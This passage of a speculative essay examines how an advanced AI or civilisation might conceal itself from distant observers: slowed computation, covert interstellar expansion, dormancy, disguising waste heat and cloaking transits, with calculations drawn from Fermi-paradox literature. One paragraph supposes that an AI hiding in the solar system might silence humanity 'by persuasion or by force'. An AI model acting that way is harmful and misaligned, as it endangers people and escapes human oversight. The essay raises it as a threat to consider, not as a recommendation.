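An AI could make itself harder to detect by slowing down, whereas a biological population has to keep its members warm and fed. If each step of computation takes the same energy, an AI that thinks at a thousandth of its normal speed needs a thousandth of the power and gives off a thousandth of the heat. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so an observer would have to be about 32 times closer to notice it. The volume of space from which it could be detected would shrink by a factor of about 32,000.

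An AI could also hide by being small. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a 30-gram machine as a seed for settling other galaxies, but the same machine could instead sit on a comet and do very little. An AI does not need a temperate planet or sunlight, so with a store of fuel it could live between the stars, where it would block no starlight and fewer searchers would think to look. This fits Kent's suggestion that some species may go unnoticed because they are hard to recognise as living or use resources that nobody else values.

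An advanced AI could also be patient. Kent suggests that a thoughtful species might watch the sky for a long time before doing anything that would reveal its existence. Humans would have to persuade hundreds of generations to keep to such a plan, but an AI could carry it out with one memory and one set of aims, provided those aims did not drift.

Running slowly is dangerous because rivals can develop in what seems like a short time. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider civilisations that slow their clocks by travelling at nearly the speed of light or by orbiting close to a huge black hole. If their clocks ran 10,000 times slower, a rival that took 10,000 years to develop would seem to do so within a year. Reiss and Feng consider such rivals, together with the fragility of very fast ships, a strong motive for dark forest behaviour.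 The same arithmetic applies to an AI that merely computes slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, the 250 years or so since the first steam-powered factories would feel like three months. The AI could leave a small part of itself running at full speed to keep watch, though this would use some of the energy it was trying to save.

Naudé applies the dark forest to AI mainly by treating alien AIs as the hunters. The online essay *the silent war* applies it to rival AIs on Earth that fight one another in secret. A commenter objects that an AI can be sure of an enemy's weak points only by breaking into the enemy's systems, and the enemy may notice the intrusion. An AI that wants to stay hidden on a computer network may therefore have to remain ignorant of its rivals. It would be better off in space, where a telescope can collect light from a neighbour without sending anything back.

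### One leak is enough

A civilisation stays hidden only if everyone in it does. Suppose it contains 1,000 independent groups, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying quiet for a century. The chance that they all stay quiet for one century is about 37 per cent, and for ten centuries it is less than one in 20,000. A single, equally reliable AI would have a 99 per cent chance of staying quiet for ten centuries, if it did not split into copies with aims of their own. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes a similar point about whole civilisations. If they are all hiding or have all destroyed themselves, whatever causes this must be extremely reliable, because even a 1 per cent failure rate could leave many for us to see.

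The people who built the AI could also reveal its presence. Kent argues that even a species that wants only to hide may attack its noisy neighbours, because they draw predators to the area and will probably get noisier. For an AI hiding in the solar system, the nearest noisy neighbours would be humans. It might move away, but Kent notes that searching for a new home could attract attention. It might instead try to keep humanity quiet, by persuasion or by force, so even an AI that only wanted to hide could be dangerous to people.

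### Hiding compared with growing

The main weakness of Ou's inequality is that it compares two agents of the same strength, one that broadcasts and one that does not. An AI that expands becomes easier to find but may also become harder to kill. In the example above, the hider's total risk was 1.5 per cent. Even if expansion made detection certain, the expanding AI would be safer than the hider if its new strength cut the danger after detection from 6 per cent to less than 1.5 per cent. A very large *M* does not settle whether to hide or expand, because it makes every reduction in risk more valuable, including one that comes from better defences.

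Hiding may also become riskier over time. A 10 per cent chance of being found in each century means a 65 per cent chance within ten centuries and a 99.5 per cent chance within fifty. The neighbours' telescopes will probably improve too, and the technological explosion that makes those neighbours frightening should eventually let them see through any fixed disguise. A hider that has not grown will then face them with only the strength it had at the start. Growing does not guarantee safety either, since neighbours may strike early at an agent that looks likely to become a threat, as Baum and colleagues warned.

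Hiding also leaves resources unused. Kent suggests that humanity may have to learn to live more or less indefinitely on the resources of the solar system alone. An AI that could settle a million stars, and valued each of them equally, would give up all but a millionth of that value by staying at one. On these figures, it should hide only if expanding would leave it less than about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. In the inequality, this loss is part of *C*, what the AI gives up by hiding, which looks small only if hiding means little more than switching off a transmitter.

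In a second simulation by Ou, civilisations become easier to find as they grow, whether or not they broadcast. Most of those that lasted had stopped broadcasting but kept growing. Their size protected them, because non-hostile civilisations struck most of the much smaller ones they found, but only 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. Ou offers the simulation as an illustration rather than as evidence about the universe, and its outcome depends on the assumption that strong civilisations lose very little by striking. Under those assumptions, the simulation supports radio silence but gives an AI no reason to stay small.

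## The case for expanding while hiding it

An agent that wants the protection of size without attracting attention could try to expand in secret. Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Hidden universal expansion* describes one way to do this. The agent sends out probes immediately but delays building Dyson swarms and other large structures until it has surrounded anyone who might be watching.

Armstrong does not think the neighbours could resist, but he thinks they might flee. He suggests that with a hundred years' warning, humanity could rush to build advanced AI, surround the Sun with collectors and launch escape ships at a large fraction of the speed of light. The expander might never catch them, and over billions of years the escapees could develop weapons to use against it.

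### How much warning a front gives

Suppose an observer lives at a distance *D* from the expander's home star, and the expander does something visible there on the day its first probes leave. The light takes a time *D*/*c* to arrive and the probes take *D*/*v*, so the observer's warning is

*D*(1/*v* − 1/*c*).

After a time *t*, the light has filled a sphere of radius *ct* and the probes have filled one of radius *vt*. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the lit region that the expander has not yet reached is

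1 − (*v*/*c*)³.

| Speed of the front | Warning at one million light-years | Share of the lit region not yet reached | Distance over which a 50-year delay removes all warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 1,000,000 years | 87.5% | 50 light-years |
| 0.9*c* | 111,000 years | 27.1% | 450 light-years |
| 0.99*c* | 10,100 years | 3.0% | 4,950 light-years |

A comment under *Hidden universal expansion* gives the share as (*v*/*c*)³, but its percentages match the formula above, apart from a small error.

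Armstrong expected delays of years or decades. As the last column shows, that is enough to surprise neighbours a few thousand light-years away if the front is very fast. To cross a million light-years at 0.99*c* without giving any warning, the expander would have to leave its home star undeveloped for 10,100 years. It could develop the stars it settled later after a shorter delay, because they would be closer to the observer and so give less warning. At a star 1,000 light-years from the observer, the delay would be only ten years.

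Waiting is also hardest at the home star, because it has to power the first launches. Armstrong and Sandberg's own plan for reaching other galaxies uses a third of the Sun's output, which would make the Sun very conspicuous. In the comments, Armstrong conceded that he was not yet convinced that launches near the speed of light could be discreet without using many resources. Probes at that speed may also need visible shielding against interstellar dust.

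### What a fast front gains by stealth

A faster expansion front needs less hiding because it arrives sooner after the light that would reveal it. One of Reiss and Feng's vessels, travelling fast enough for its clocks to run 10,000 times slow, would finish a one-light-year journey only 0.15 seconds after the light emitted at its departure.

Olson's models of expansion between galaxies confirm the pattern. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, an observer can see a civilisation before it arrives only if it started between *vX* and *cX* away, where *X* is the time since it appeared, corrected for the expansion of the universe. This gives the same share, 1 − (*v*/*c*)³. If such civilisations appear at the rate that best fits the date of humanity's own arrival, Olson estimates that they should cover 39 per cent of Earth's sky when their fronts move at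 0.1*c*, but only 0.07 per cent at 0.9*c*. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, the average number of visible civilisations is below one in every scenario with a speed of 0.9*c*.

A neighbour that sees the expansion front may not be able to claim much space. Olson gives a formula for how much an observer can still claim if it starts expanding, at the same speed, on the day it first sees the other civilisation. If both expand at 0.5*c*, the formula gives a neighbour three billion light-years away 35 per cent of the space it could have claimed without a competitor. The share falls to 6 per cent at 0.9*c* and 0.6 per cent at 0.99*c*. Stealth could deny the neighbour at most these shares.

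But a neighbour may care more about time than about its share of the universe. Even if the expansion moves at 0.99*c*, anyone more than 9,900 light-years away gets at least a century of warning, which Armstrong thinks might be enough to escape. One commenter on his post doubts that the warning would change anything, because a civilisation that wants to settle the universe should already be doing so as fast as it can, and one that does not want to has no need to react. The second claim is weak, since a civilisation content at home might still leave to avoid being overrun. Stealth is therefore most useful against neighbours that would stay home unless they saw a threat.

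Another commenter thinks Armstrong has the wrong agents hiding. In this view, agents at the front are competing for open space and would lose too much by hiding, while those far behind it have already secured their territory and gain most from being hard to find. The geometry partly supports this, because the earliest warning comes from the home star. An expander that hides only its newest outposts is still detectable at its centre.

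A civilisation can hide almost all of its expansion if it delays visible engineering for long enough. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treats the delay between the unseen probes and the first visible engineering as construction time, but it would serve equally well to hide the expansion. In one scenario, the probes travel at 0.94*c* and the delay is 800 million years. Civilisations have by now taken 98.8 per cent of the universe, yet observers in only 2.5 per cent of the rest can see any sign of it.

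This works because space stretches during the delay. If the probes pass one galaxy a million years after another, the two will also change visibly a million years apart, but by then the distance between them will have grown. If the front is fast enough and the delay long enough, the visible change spreads faster than light. No signal travels faster than light, since the probes delivered their instructions long before. Few agents would need to do this. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) finds that we might see nobody beyond the Milky Way even if others had already filled a substantial fraction of the universe.

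### Expanding and then going to sleep

Armstrong wrote his post to accompany a paper about a much longer silence. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that old civilisations may have expanded quickly and then gone dormant until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the biological term for dormancy through a hot summer.

The reason for waiting is Landauer's limit. A computer that erases one bit of information at temperature *T* must give off at least

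*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by making each step of a calculation reversible, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. In the long run the coldest place to send the heat is the cosmic background radiation, which is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and each joule will then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass, turned into energy at that point, would support more computing than burning the whole observable universe today.

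They accept that the real gain would be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the universe will reach in some 270 billion years, quantum effects rather than heat would cause most errors. Waiting until then would still multiply the total computation by roughly 300 million.

An agent could in principle sleep at home, because it gains far more from waiting than from conquest, but it might wake to find that others had taken everything. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect it to expand first and leave something like police probes on guard, which would also stop its own members from starting early. The sleepers would be hard to detect even without trying to hide, because they would use hardly any energy.

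Armstrong himself found a gap in this argument. Even a sleeping civilisation should want machines to gather the gas between galaxies and keep stars from drifting away, and others could see that work. The paper estimates that steering a galaxy clear of a collision over a billion years, for example, would give off as much light as 500 trillion Suns.

The physics has a more serious problem. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that a computer does not have to send its heat to the background radiation. If an agent owns a hot body of matter and a cool one, a heat engine running between them can power the erasures and put the resulting disorder into the cooler body until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits the agent can erase depends on how far the bodies are from equilibrium, not on the temperature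 of the sky, so it gains nothing by waiting.

The universe today is full of such differences. Waiting would help only after an agent controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every difference within it. Even cold, inert matter would be useful, because the agent could build containers from it, trap background radiation inside them and use it as a new cool body. On this argument, an agent has no reason to sleep now, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is one more reason to take control of as much of it as possible.

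An AI still has one reason to run quietly, which is that slowing down could reduce its heat output by more than it reduces its speed. Driving a computation forward produces something like friction, and Bennett and colleagues note that the energy this uses per step is inversely proportional to the time each step takes. If friction were the main source of heat, an AI that thought at a thousandth of its normal speed would give off heat at a millionth of its normal rate, rather than the thousandth that a fixed amount of energy per step implies. It could not slow down indefinitely, because errors would build up between steps.

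### Spreading without building

An agent could also spread without building anything large. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) imagines AI-run probes of about 10 kilograms that lie dormant for long periods and make only two or three copies each, under regular audits. There are about 10,000 target stars within 100 light-years, so an agent that spread its launches over 10,000 years would send one probe a year.

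Launching each probe at a tenth of the speed of light takes 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules, or about 140 megawatts over a year with a perfectly efficient launcher. Carrying fuel for braking would multiply this by about 12 with the kind of fission rocket Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, but the total would still be less than two gigawatts, about the output of one large power station.

A slow expansion can be very hard to detect, and it needs to be. If a front moving at a tenth of the speed of light were visible, an observer 100 light-years away would get 900 years of warning before it arrived. The main danger is a faster, more visible rival. A front moving at 0.9*c* covers nine times the distance in the same time and takes in 729 times the volume.

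An agent might have reasons to stay quiet long after it had spread. Vinding (2024), in *Silent cosmic rulers*, suggests several:

- Outposts that stay small and evenly spread may be less likely to drift apart or fight.
- Young civilisations may be worth studying undisturbed.
- Unknown neighbours may be hostile.
- Advanced civilisations may settle on restraint because a coalition would punish anyone who grabbed too much, much as states mostly leave international waters alone.

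Vinding adds that a more advanced mind may have motives we cannot think of. That is true, but it would support expanding openly just as well as expanding in secret.

Vinding's expanders let life evolve on the worlds they control and step in only when a civilisation might become a rival, so they could already be here. Vinding had argued earlier, in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023), that nobody should be more than 99.99 per cent sure that no aliens are nearby, because silent or rarely visible ones are more plausible than people usually admit.

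Vinding also argues from our own existence. Loud expanders that took over every planet would prevent observers like us from evolving, while quiet ones would leave room for many. Our existence is therefore evidence for quiet expansion, if we should favour theories in proportion to the number of observers like us that they predict. Philosophers disagree about that rule, so Vinding warns against drawing strong conclusions. The argument also depends on the expanders leaving life alone. An agent that hid out of fear might not, since a young civilisation with radio could attract attention to its territory.

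### Unused stars and strength in reserve

An obvious objection is waste. A quiet expander lets its stars shine into empty space when it could be using their light.

How much an agent loses by letting a star shine depends on its technology. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its life. An agent that could convert matter directly into energy would therefore lose very little. One that could only fuse hydrogen, which releases about 0.7 per cent of the mass, would lose about a tenth of the energy it could ever get from the star. Hiding for a limited time wastes far less. The 10,100 years in the earlier example are about a millionth of the Sun's life.

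The delay matters more if others are competing for the same space. Olson compares a civilisation that expands at 0.5*c* and takes 10 million years to develop each region with one that expands at 0.52*c* and takes 100 million years. The faster one ends up with more space if it starts early, while there is plenty of empty space, but the one with the shorter delay does better if it starts late, in a crowded universe.

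Leaving stars unused also makes the agent weaker. Probes running on a power station's worth of energy could not fight a Dyson swarm. One commenter on Armstrong's post thinks that a few thousand tonnes of observatories and industry in each system would be enough to beat any small probe that arrived later, but against a larger attack the agent would have to build its own swarm in time.

On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, this takes about 31 years. By the warning formula, the agent would need lookouts 31 light-years away to get 31 years' notice of a craft travelling at half the speed of light. The distance rises to about 280 light-years for a craft at 0.9*c* and about 3,100 for one at 0.99*c*. An agent that had quietly settled out to the necessary distance could wait until an attack had begun before arming itself. An agent hiding on a single comet would not have enough time, nor would one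 that had spread only 100 light-years if the attacking craft travelled at 0.9*c* or faster.

### Keeping every outpost quiet

Quiet expansion also requires every outpost to keep to the plan. For 10,000 outposts to have a 99 per cent chance of all staying quiet, each must have no more than about a one-in-a-million chance of failing. A single visible swarm would show that somebody was there and give others a reason to look more closely, even though it would not reveal the other 9,999 outposts.

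Vinding replies that an advanced civilisation could be very good at controlling its members, and that the quiet majority could overpower a few rebels. Distance makes rebels harder to stop. Suppose a rebel outpost starts taking a planet apart, and the nearest loyal outpost is five light-years away and has craft that travel at half the speed of light. The news takes five years to arrive and the craft take ten, so they get there in year 15 of a 31-year project. Most of the material leaves the planet in the last four years, so they may be in time to stop anything that distant observers would notice. From ten light-years away they would arrive in year 30, which is too late. At a tenth of light speed, which Ivliev's probes might reach, help from five light-years away would not arrive until year 55.

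An AI that expands slowly and quietly would therefore need a guard in every system, able to act without waiting for help. If the guards are copies of the AI that runs the outpost, they may share any flaw that leads it to rebel.

An agent that let young civilisations grow up inside its territory would also need its guards to watch them and stop them before they built a carelessly designed superintelligence. Olson remarks that just one such superintelligence could expand visibly across the universe, even if advanced species tended to lose interest in worldly gain.

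## Can a large user of energy hide its heat?

An outpost's heat largely determines how much it can do without attracting attention. A machine that kept its waste heat inside would get hotter until it failed, so anything that runs steadily has to shed energy as fast as it takes it in.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* turns this into a budget that applies to any agent, whatever its technology:

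α + ε = γ + ν′

| Term | Meaning | Humanity's value |
|---|---|---|
| α | starlight the agent collects | about 10⁻⁷ (solar panels only) |
| ε | power from other sources, such as coal or nuclear reactors | about 10⁻⁴ |
| γ | power radiated as waste heat | about 10⁻⁴ |
| ν′ | power that leaves in any other form, such as radio waves, neutrinos or moving spacecraft | negligible |

Each term is a fraction of the available starlight, which is the light reaching the planet, the star's output or the galaxy's output, depending on the agent's size. Together with the temperature of the waste heat, *T*, the letters suggest the budget's name, AGENT. The original paper wrote the last term as ν, but Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, add the prime because ν also stands for frequency.

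Suppose an agent collects 10 per cent of its star's light, gets energy equal to another 1 per cent from fusion, and sends 2 per cent away as radio waves. It must then radiate the remaining 9 per cent as heat. Leaving the star alone would not help if the agent used as much energy from elsewhere. It could obtain about as much power as the Sun gives off by feeding a rotating black hole one Jupiter's mass over five billion years. This would block no starlight, but the agent would still have to get rid of all that energy.

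### Cold radiators are large, not faint

A surface at temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. To shed a power *P*, an agent therefore needs

area = *P* / σ*T*⁴.

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Suppose a shell absorbed all the Sun's light and radiated the energy as heat at 300 K, about room temperature. Each square metre would radiate 459 watts, so the shell would need an area of 8.3 × 10²³ square metres, which means a radius of 1.7 AU (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The table repeats the calculation for colder shells and gives the mass of each, assuming one gram per square metre.

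| Temperature | Radius | Mass | Wavelength where the glow peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | about that of Ceres, the largest asteroid | 0.01 mm |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 1.4 Earths | 0.1 mm |
| 10 K | 1,500 AU | 110 Earths | 0.3 mm |
| 3 K | 0.5 light-years | 0.13 Suns | 1 mm |

The coldest shell is so large partly because the cosmic background radiation, at 2.7 K, warms it almost as fast as it cools. Accounting for this warming replaces *T*⁴ in the formula with *T*⁴ − 2.7⁴ and nearly doubles the radius. Panels that radiated from both faces would need half the area.

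All four shells give off the same 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Amiri (2026) states in *Dyson spheres on H–R diagram* that a complete sphere's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its radius, while its total power stays fixed. Garrett (2026) calculates in *Slysh haloes* that a 10 K swarm would look 14 times as bright as a 30 K swarm of the same power at a wavelength just under a millimetre. Cooling can hide an agent from telescopes built for warm objects while making it easier to see with those built for cold objects.

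It is also unclear whether agents would choose to run cold for other reasons. Garrett expects them to, because erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, by Jason Wright, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by accounting for the material needed. A sphere at 300 K can convert about 95 per cent of the starlight into work. Cooling it to 30 K raises this to 99.5 per cent but requires 10,000 times the area. The gain for computing is larger, about tenfold, but still far smaller than the increase in mass. An agent with only a little material does best by putting it very close to the star, where it would glow hot.

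Garrett accepts this arithmetic but replies that thin film may be so easy to make that energy, not mass, is the limit. At 12 K, with film weighing five grams per square metre, a swarm using as much power as humanity would weigh a fifth as much as Halley's comet. The two views suit different agents. An agent that wants results soon from little material should run hot, while one that expects to live for billions of years on a fixed supply has more reason to run cold. An observer who does not know the agent's priorities has to search at both temperatures.

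Reusing the heat does not reduce it either. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) suggests surrounding one swarm with a second that runs on the first one's waste heat. Wright calculates that five nested shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could do work totaling 3.6 times the star's output, because each shell reuses the same energy. But the outermost shell still has to release the star's full output as heat.

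### Staying within the natural supply

The most reliable way to give off less heat is to use less power. Garrett estimates that a survey with SCUBA-2, a camera on a telescope in Hawaii, could detect a swarm of cold machines 33 light-years away if it gave off about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, which is 3.5 million times humanity's power use. A civilisation that used as much power as ours could therefore run on cold machines around a nearby star without that survey detecting its heat.

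An agent could use even more power if it took only light that would have become heat anyway. The Moon absorbs about 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight and radiates nearly all of it back as heat. If an AI covered the Moon with solar panels that reflected as much light as the rock does now, it could use hundreds of times as much power as humanity without increasing the total heat the Moon radiates. A nearby observer could still see that the surface had changed, or that its warm and cold areas had moved, but these changes would be much harder to see from another star.

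This works only up to the amount of light that planets, moons and asteroids already intercept. Any collector in open space captures light that would otherwise escape as starlight and turns it into additional infrared.

A dim star also limits how bright an agent can become. By Amiri's figures, a complete sphere around one white dwarf, the small remnant of a dead star, would emit 3.1 × 10²² watts, about 12,000 times less than the Sun. An equally sensitive observer would have to be 110 times closer to detect it. But a white dwarf has a simple spectrum, which makes any extra infrared light look suspicious.

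### Sending the energy somewhere else

A sphere can send some of its energy away as radio waves or laser light instead of heat, but the second law of thermodynamics limits how much. Starlight brings in some entropy, or disorder, which an orderly beam cannot carry away. A 290 K sphere around a star with a surface at 5,800 K must release at least 290/5,800, or 5 per cent, of the energy as heat. At best, beaming away the other 95 per cent would make the sphere's heat 20 times fainter, and an observer would have to be about 4.5 times closer to detect it.

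Exporting energy would cool a Dyson sphere. By Wright's formulas, a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would settle at about 390 K if it used all the energy it collected. If it exported as much as possible, it would settle at about 160 K and release only 3 per cent of that energy as heat.

Beaming away starlight is a poor way to hide a computer, because the beam carries away energy that the computer has not used. Computing creates more entropy, which has to leave as heat. An agent that collected starlight only to beam it away would be just as well hidden if it collected none.

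The agent could instead beam the power to other places and use it there. If it divided its work evenly among 10,000 widely separated sites, each would be 10,000 times fainter, and an observer would have to be 100 times closer to notice it. Each site would then be detectable from a volume of space a million times smaller, so the total volume for all 10,000 sites would shrink by a factor of 100. This gives an agent a reason to spread out as well as to stay small, provided the beams do not give it away.

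#### Aiming the heat

An agent could also radiate its heat only in directions where it expects no observers. Avoiding half the sky takes no extra radiating area. At 300 K, a flat disc 3.4 AU in radius could shed the Sun's whole output from one face. Using a narrower beam is harder because optics cannot reduce étendue, the area of a beam multiplied by the range of directions in which it travels. Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala (2016), in *Life under a black sun*, use this rule to work out how a planet could exchange heat with a black hole. For a radiator, the rule means that confining the heat to 1 per cent of the sky takes an opening with about 25 times the disc's area, or a radius of 17 AU.

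If the agent aimed its waste heat into a beam covering a hundredth of the sky, anyone inside the beam would see it as 100 times brighter and could detect it from ten times as far away. If observers were spread evenly through space, the beam would expose the agent to ten times as many observers as radiating in all directions would. Aiming therefore helps only if the agent knows where the observers are or can pick a direction with few stars. In the Milky Way, it could point the beam straight out of the galaxy's thin disc.

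The mirrors would also leak heat. If they absorbed a thousandth of the heat, they would warm to about 20 K and radiate 3.8 × 10²³ watts in other directions. That is more than a thousand times the minimum SCUBA-2 could detect from 33 light-years away.

#### A black hole as a drain

A black hole absorbs heat without sending any back, apart from a negligible amount of radiation of its own. Its weakness as a drain is its size. In a design by Opatrný and colleagues, a shell surrounds the hole and radiates inwards, and the hole absorbs as much as a surface of area

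*A* = 108π*G*²*M*²/*c*⁴,

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* the mass of the hole. For a hole as massive as the Sun, this is only about 740 square kilometres. At 300 K, it could take in 340 gigawatts, about 2 per cent of humanity's power use. To swallow the Sun's entire output, the heat would have to arrive at 1.7 million K, far hotter than the starlight it came from.

Larger black holes can absorb much more heat at a given temperature, since their area grows with the square of their mass. The Milky Way's central black hole, at about four million solar masses, could absorb the Sun's output at roughly 870 K. Absorbing it at 300 K would take a hole of 33 million solar masses. The agent would also have to move its work to the hole and keep gas from falling in, because infalling gas shines brightly. A small black hole is therefore a more realistic heat sink for a user with modest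 energy needs. The 340 gigawatts it could absorb is well over a hundred times the launch power that Ivliev's slow expansion would need.

#### Storing it for later

Storing energy delays its release. Garrett puts the limit for chemical storage at around one electronvolt per atom. At that limit, a Jupiter's mass of hydrogen could store about 15 years of the Sun's output. If a sphere kept storing energy beyond such limits, it would break its own chemical bonds and eventually fly apart.

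An agent could store much more energy by turning it into matter. The Sun's output is equivalent to about four million tonnes of matter a second, and an agent could store it as antimatter, which releases the energy when it meets ordinary matter. The second law of thermodynamics would still require the agent to give off some heat while it built the store, and the rest would appear when it used the energy. Storage therefore suits an agent that wants to prepare quietly for an emergency, such as a war, when being seen would no longer matter.

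Unknown physics might provide a better way to get rid of heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* considers machines that give off their heat as neutrinos or dump energy into dark matter or dark energy. Nobody knows how to do any of this on the scale required. If it turned out to be easy, searches for waste heat could miss even very large users of energy.

### Looking natural

An agent that cannot avoid giving off heat may try to make it look natural. Dust is the obvious disguise because it also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. According to Wright, Dyson expected an artificial swarm to look at first like a newly forming star. He thought stray radio noise and irregular flickering, caused by starlight shining through gaps in the swarm, would reveal that it was artificial.

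Dust could hide a lot of activity from a simple survey. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* fitted its budget to an ordinary spiral galaxy as though the dust were technology, and got a γ of 20 per cent. An agent using a few per cent of such a galaxy's light would not stand out by its infrared colour alone.

Closer study makes it harder to pass off waste heat as the glow of natural dust. Curtis and colleagues point out that dust warm enough to explain a galaxy's infrared glow should also redden its visible light, whereas waste heat need not. Garrett adds that natural dust radiates poorly at long wavelengths, while solid panels radiate about equally well at all wavelengths. Silicate minerals also give many dusty discs a bump in their spectrum near 0.01 millimetres.

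To pass all these tests, an agent might have to make its collectors very much like dust. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* suggests that a society trying to get the most out of starlight would probably build them this way anyway. Ordinary panels with a special coating could imitate the spectrum, but they would radiate less efficiently. Garrett notes that a surface radiating half as well needs twice the area.

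#### Filling in the missing light

Lasers could hide a different sign, the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it (a transit). Kipping and Teachey (2016), in *A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets*, propose firing a laser at the observer during the transit to replace the missing light. To hide the Earth from a telescope like NASA's Kepler, the laser would need a peak power of about 30 megawatts for some ten hours a year. Hiding it at all wavelengths would take about 250 megawatts, and hiding it from one of the James Webb Space Telescope's instruments would take around 6,000 lasers of different colours. Hiding only the oxygen and ozone, which suggest life, would take 160 kilowatts.

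These figures are for one target star. The beam would be about 0.1 AU wide at a distance of 33 light-years, so it would miss a telescope far from the observers' planet. Kipping and Teachey also admit that astronomers could find the hidden planet from the wobble its gravity causes in its star. If the planet's orbit should take it in front of the star but the star never dims, the planet would look more suspicious than one nobody had tried to hide. A direct image would also reveal the planet.

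The power required grows in proportion to the missing light. If a swarm blocked 1 per cent of the Sun's light, the same formula shows that a ten-metre transmitter would need about seven gigawatts to replace it for one observer. Replacing it for one observer at each of 10,000 stars would take 70,000 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of what the swarm collected. However, a laser cannot cancel the heat that the swarm gives off, because it can only add light.

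### Launches, braking and fast probes

Travel between stars produces its own signs, which Vidal and colleagues treat as a separate class of technosignature. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan uses a third of the Sun's output and wastes half of that, so α is 1/3 and γ is at least 1/6. The other sixth leaves as the probes' kinetic energy, which counts toward ν′.

Launching probes with lasers is less wasteful but shines a bright light along the route. Kipping and Teachey cite powers from gigawatts to terawatts for lasers that push light sails. By their formula, a one-terawatt laser with a ten-metre transmitter would make the Sun look more than twice as bright to anyone in the beam. The beam is so narrow that few observers would be in it, but it points at the probe's destination, so any inhabitants there are the most likely to see light that misses the sail.

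A rocket has the same difficulty when it brakes, since it must fire its exhaust forwards. If one of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes arrived at a tenth of the speed of light and spent a year slowing down, it would begin braking about 3,000 AU out and lose energy at an average of 140 megawatts, too little for telescopes like ours to detect at that distance. If it slowed down in a day, it would lose an average of 52 gigawatts over the last nine AU. If all of that came out as visible light, the probe would look about as bright as a dark asteroid 100 kilometres across, which astronomers can easily detect. Slow braking is therefore much safer for a probe meant to arrive unseen, although it adds months to the journey.

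Even a coasting probe gives off some heat, because it runs into gas. In space with one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, each square metre of its front absorbs just over 20 watts at a tenth of the speed of light. At nine-tenths, it absorbs about 120 kilowatts and could reach 1,200 K. The probe's motion would shift this glow towards the blue, so from directly ahead it would look about as hot as the Sun's surface. A surface that small would be hard to see until it was close. At that speed, light it gave off one AU away would arrive only 55 seconds before the probe.

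### From whom, and for how long

How well an agent can hide depends on the distance and quality of the telescopes looking for it. The table gives the greatest distance at which SCUBA-2 could detect a cold source at about 15 K, calculated from Garrett's estimate for that instrument. The last column assumes a telescope 10,000 times as sensitive. Both columns are optimistic for the observer, because they ignore natural sources that could hide or resemble the signal.

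| Heat given off | Detectable by SCUBA-2 within | By a telescope 10,000 times as sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion watts (roughly humanity) | 1,100 AU | 1.7 light-years |
| one millionth of the Sun's output | 76 light-years | 7,600 light-years |
| 1 per cent of the Sun's output | 7,600 light-years | 760,000 light-years |
| all of the Sun's output | 76,000 light-years | 7.6 million light-years |

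An agent that used no more power than humanity could hide its heat from observers around other stars, even if their telescopes were far better than ours. One that used a large share of a star's light could not expect to hide from anyone in its galaxy who searched carefully at the right wavelengths. An agent between these extremes could hide until observers' telescopes became sensitive enough to detect it. If their sensitivity doubled every ten years, it would increase 10,000-fold in about 133 years.

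Heat is much harder to hide from an observer inside the agent's own planetary system. From one AU away, a camera as sensitive as SCUBA-2 could detect as little as about 16 megawatts of heat radiated at a low temperature, which is less than a small power station produces. An agent that suspects alien probes are nearby has to be far more careful than one that fears only distant telescopes.

Every agent has some time before its light reaches distant observers. Switching a swarm off does not stop the light that has already left, but it does limit how long each observer has to notice the swarm. If an agent ran its swarm for 50 years, every observer would have 50 years to see it, starting later for those farther away. A short burst of activity is therefore easier to miss than a steady glow, though a survey that happened to record it would have permanent evidence.

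An agent can hide its heat even better by shutting down almost completely. An object stands out by its heat only if it differs from its surroundings, and Garrett notes that starlight keeps dark objects in the Milky Way's disc at about 3.5 to 4 K even far from any star. A dormant machine at that temperature would be detectable on Dam's premise, because it is warmer than absolute zero, but it would give off no more heat than a rock of the same size. Somebody could still find it by its shape or gravity, or by visiting it.

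Observers can never be sure that they have found everyone. A hiding agent also cannot confirm that it has succeeded, because a neighbour could detect its heat without reacting.

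## What infrared searches have found, and what the silence shows

Astronomers have looked for waste heat around individual stars and in whole galaxies. Several objects looked promising, but so far nobody has found heat that needs a technological explanation. How much an agent can infer about its neighbours from these results depends on what the searches could have detected.

### Seven unusual stars

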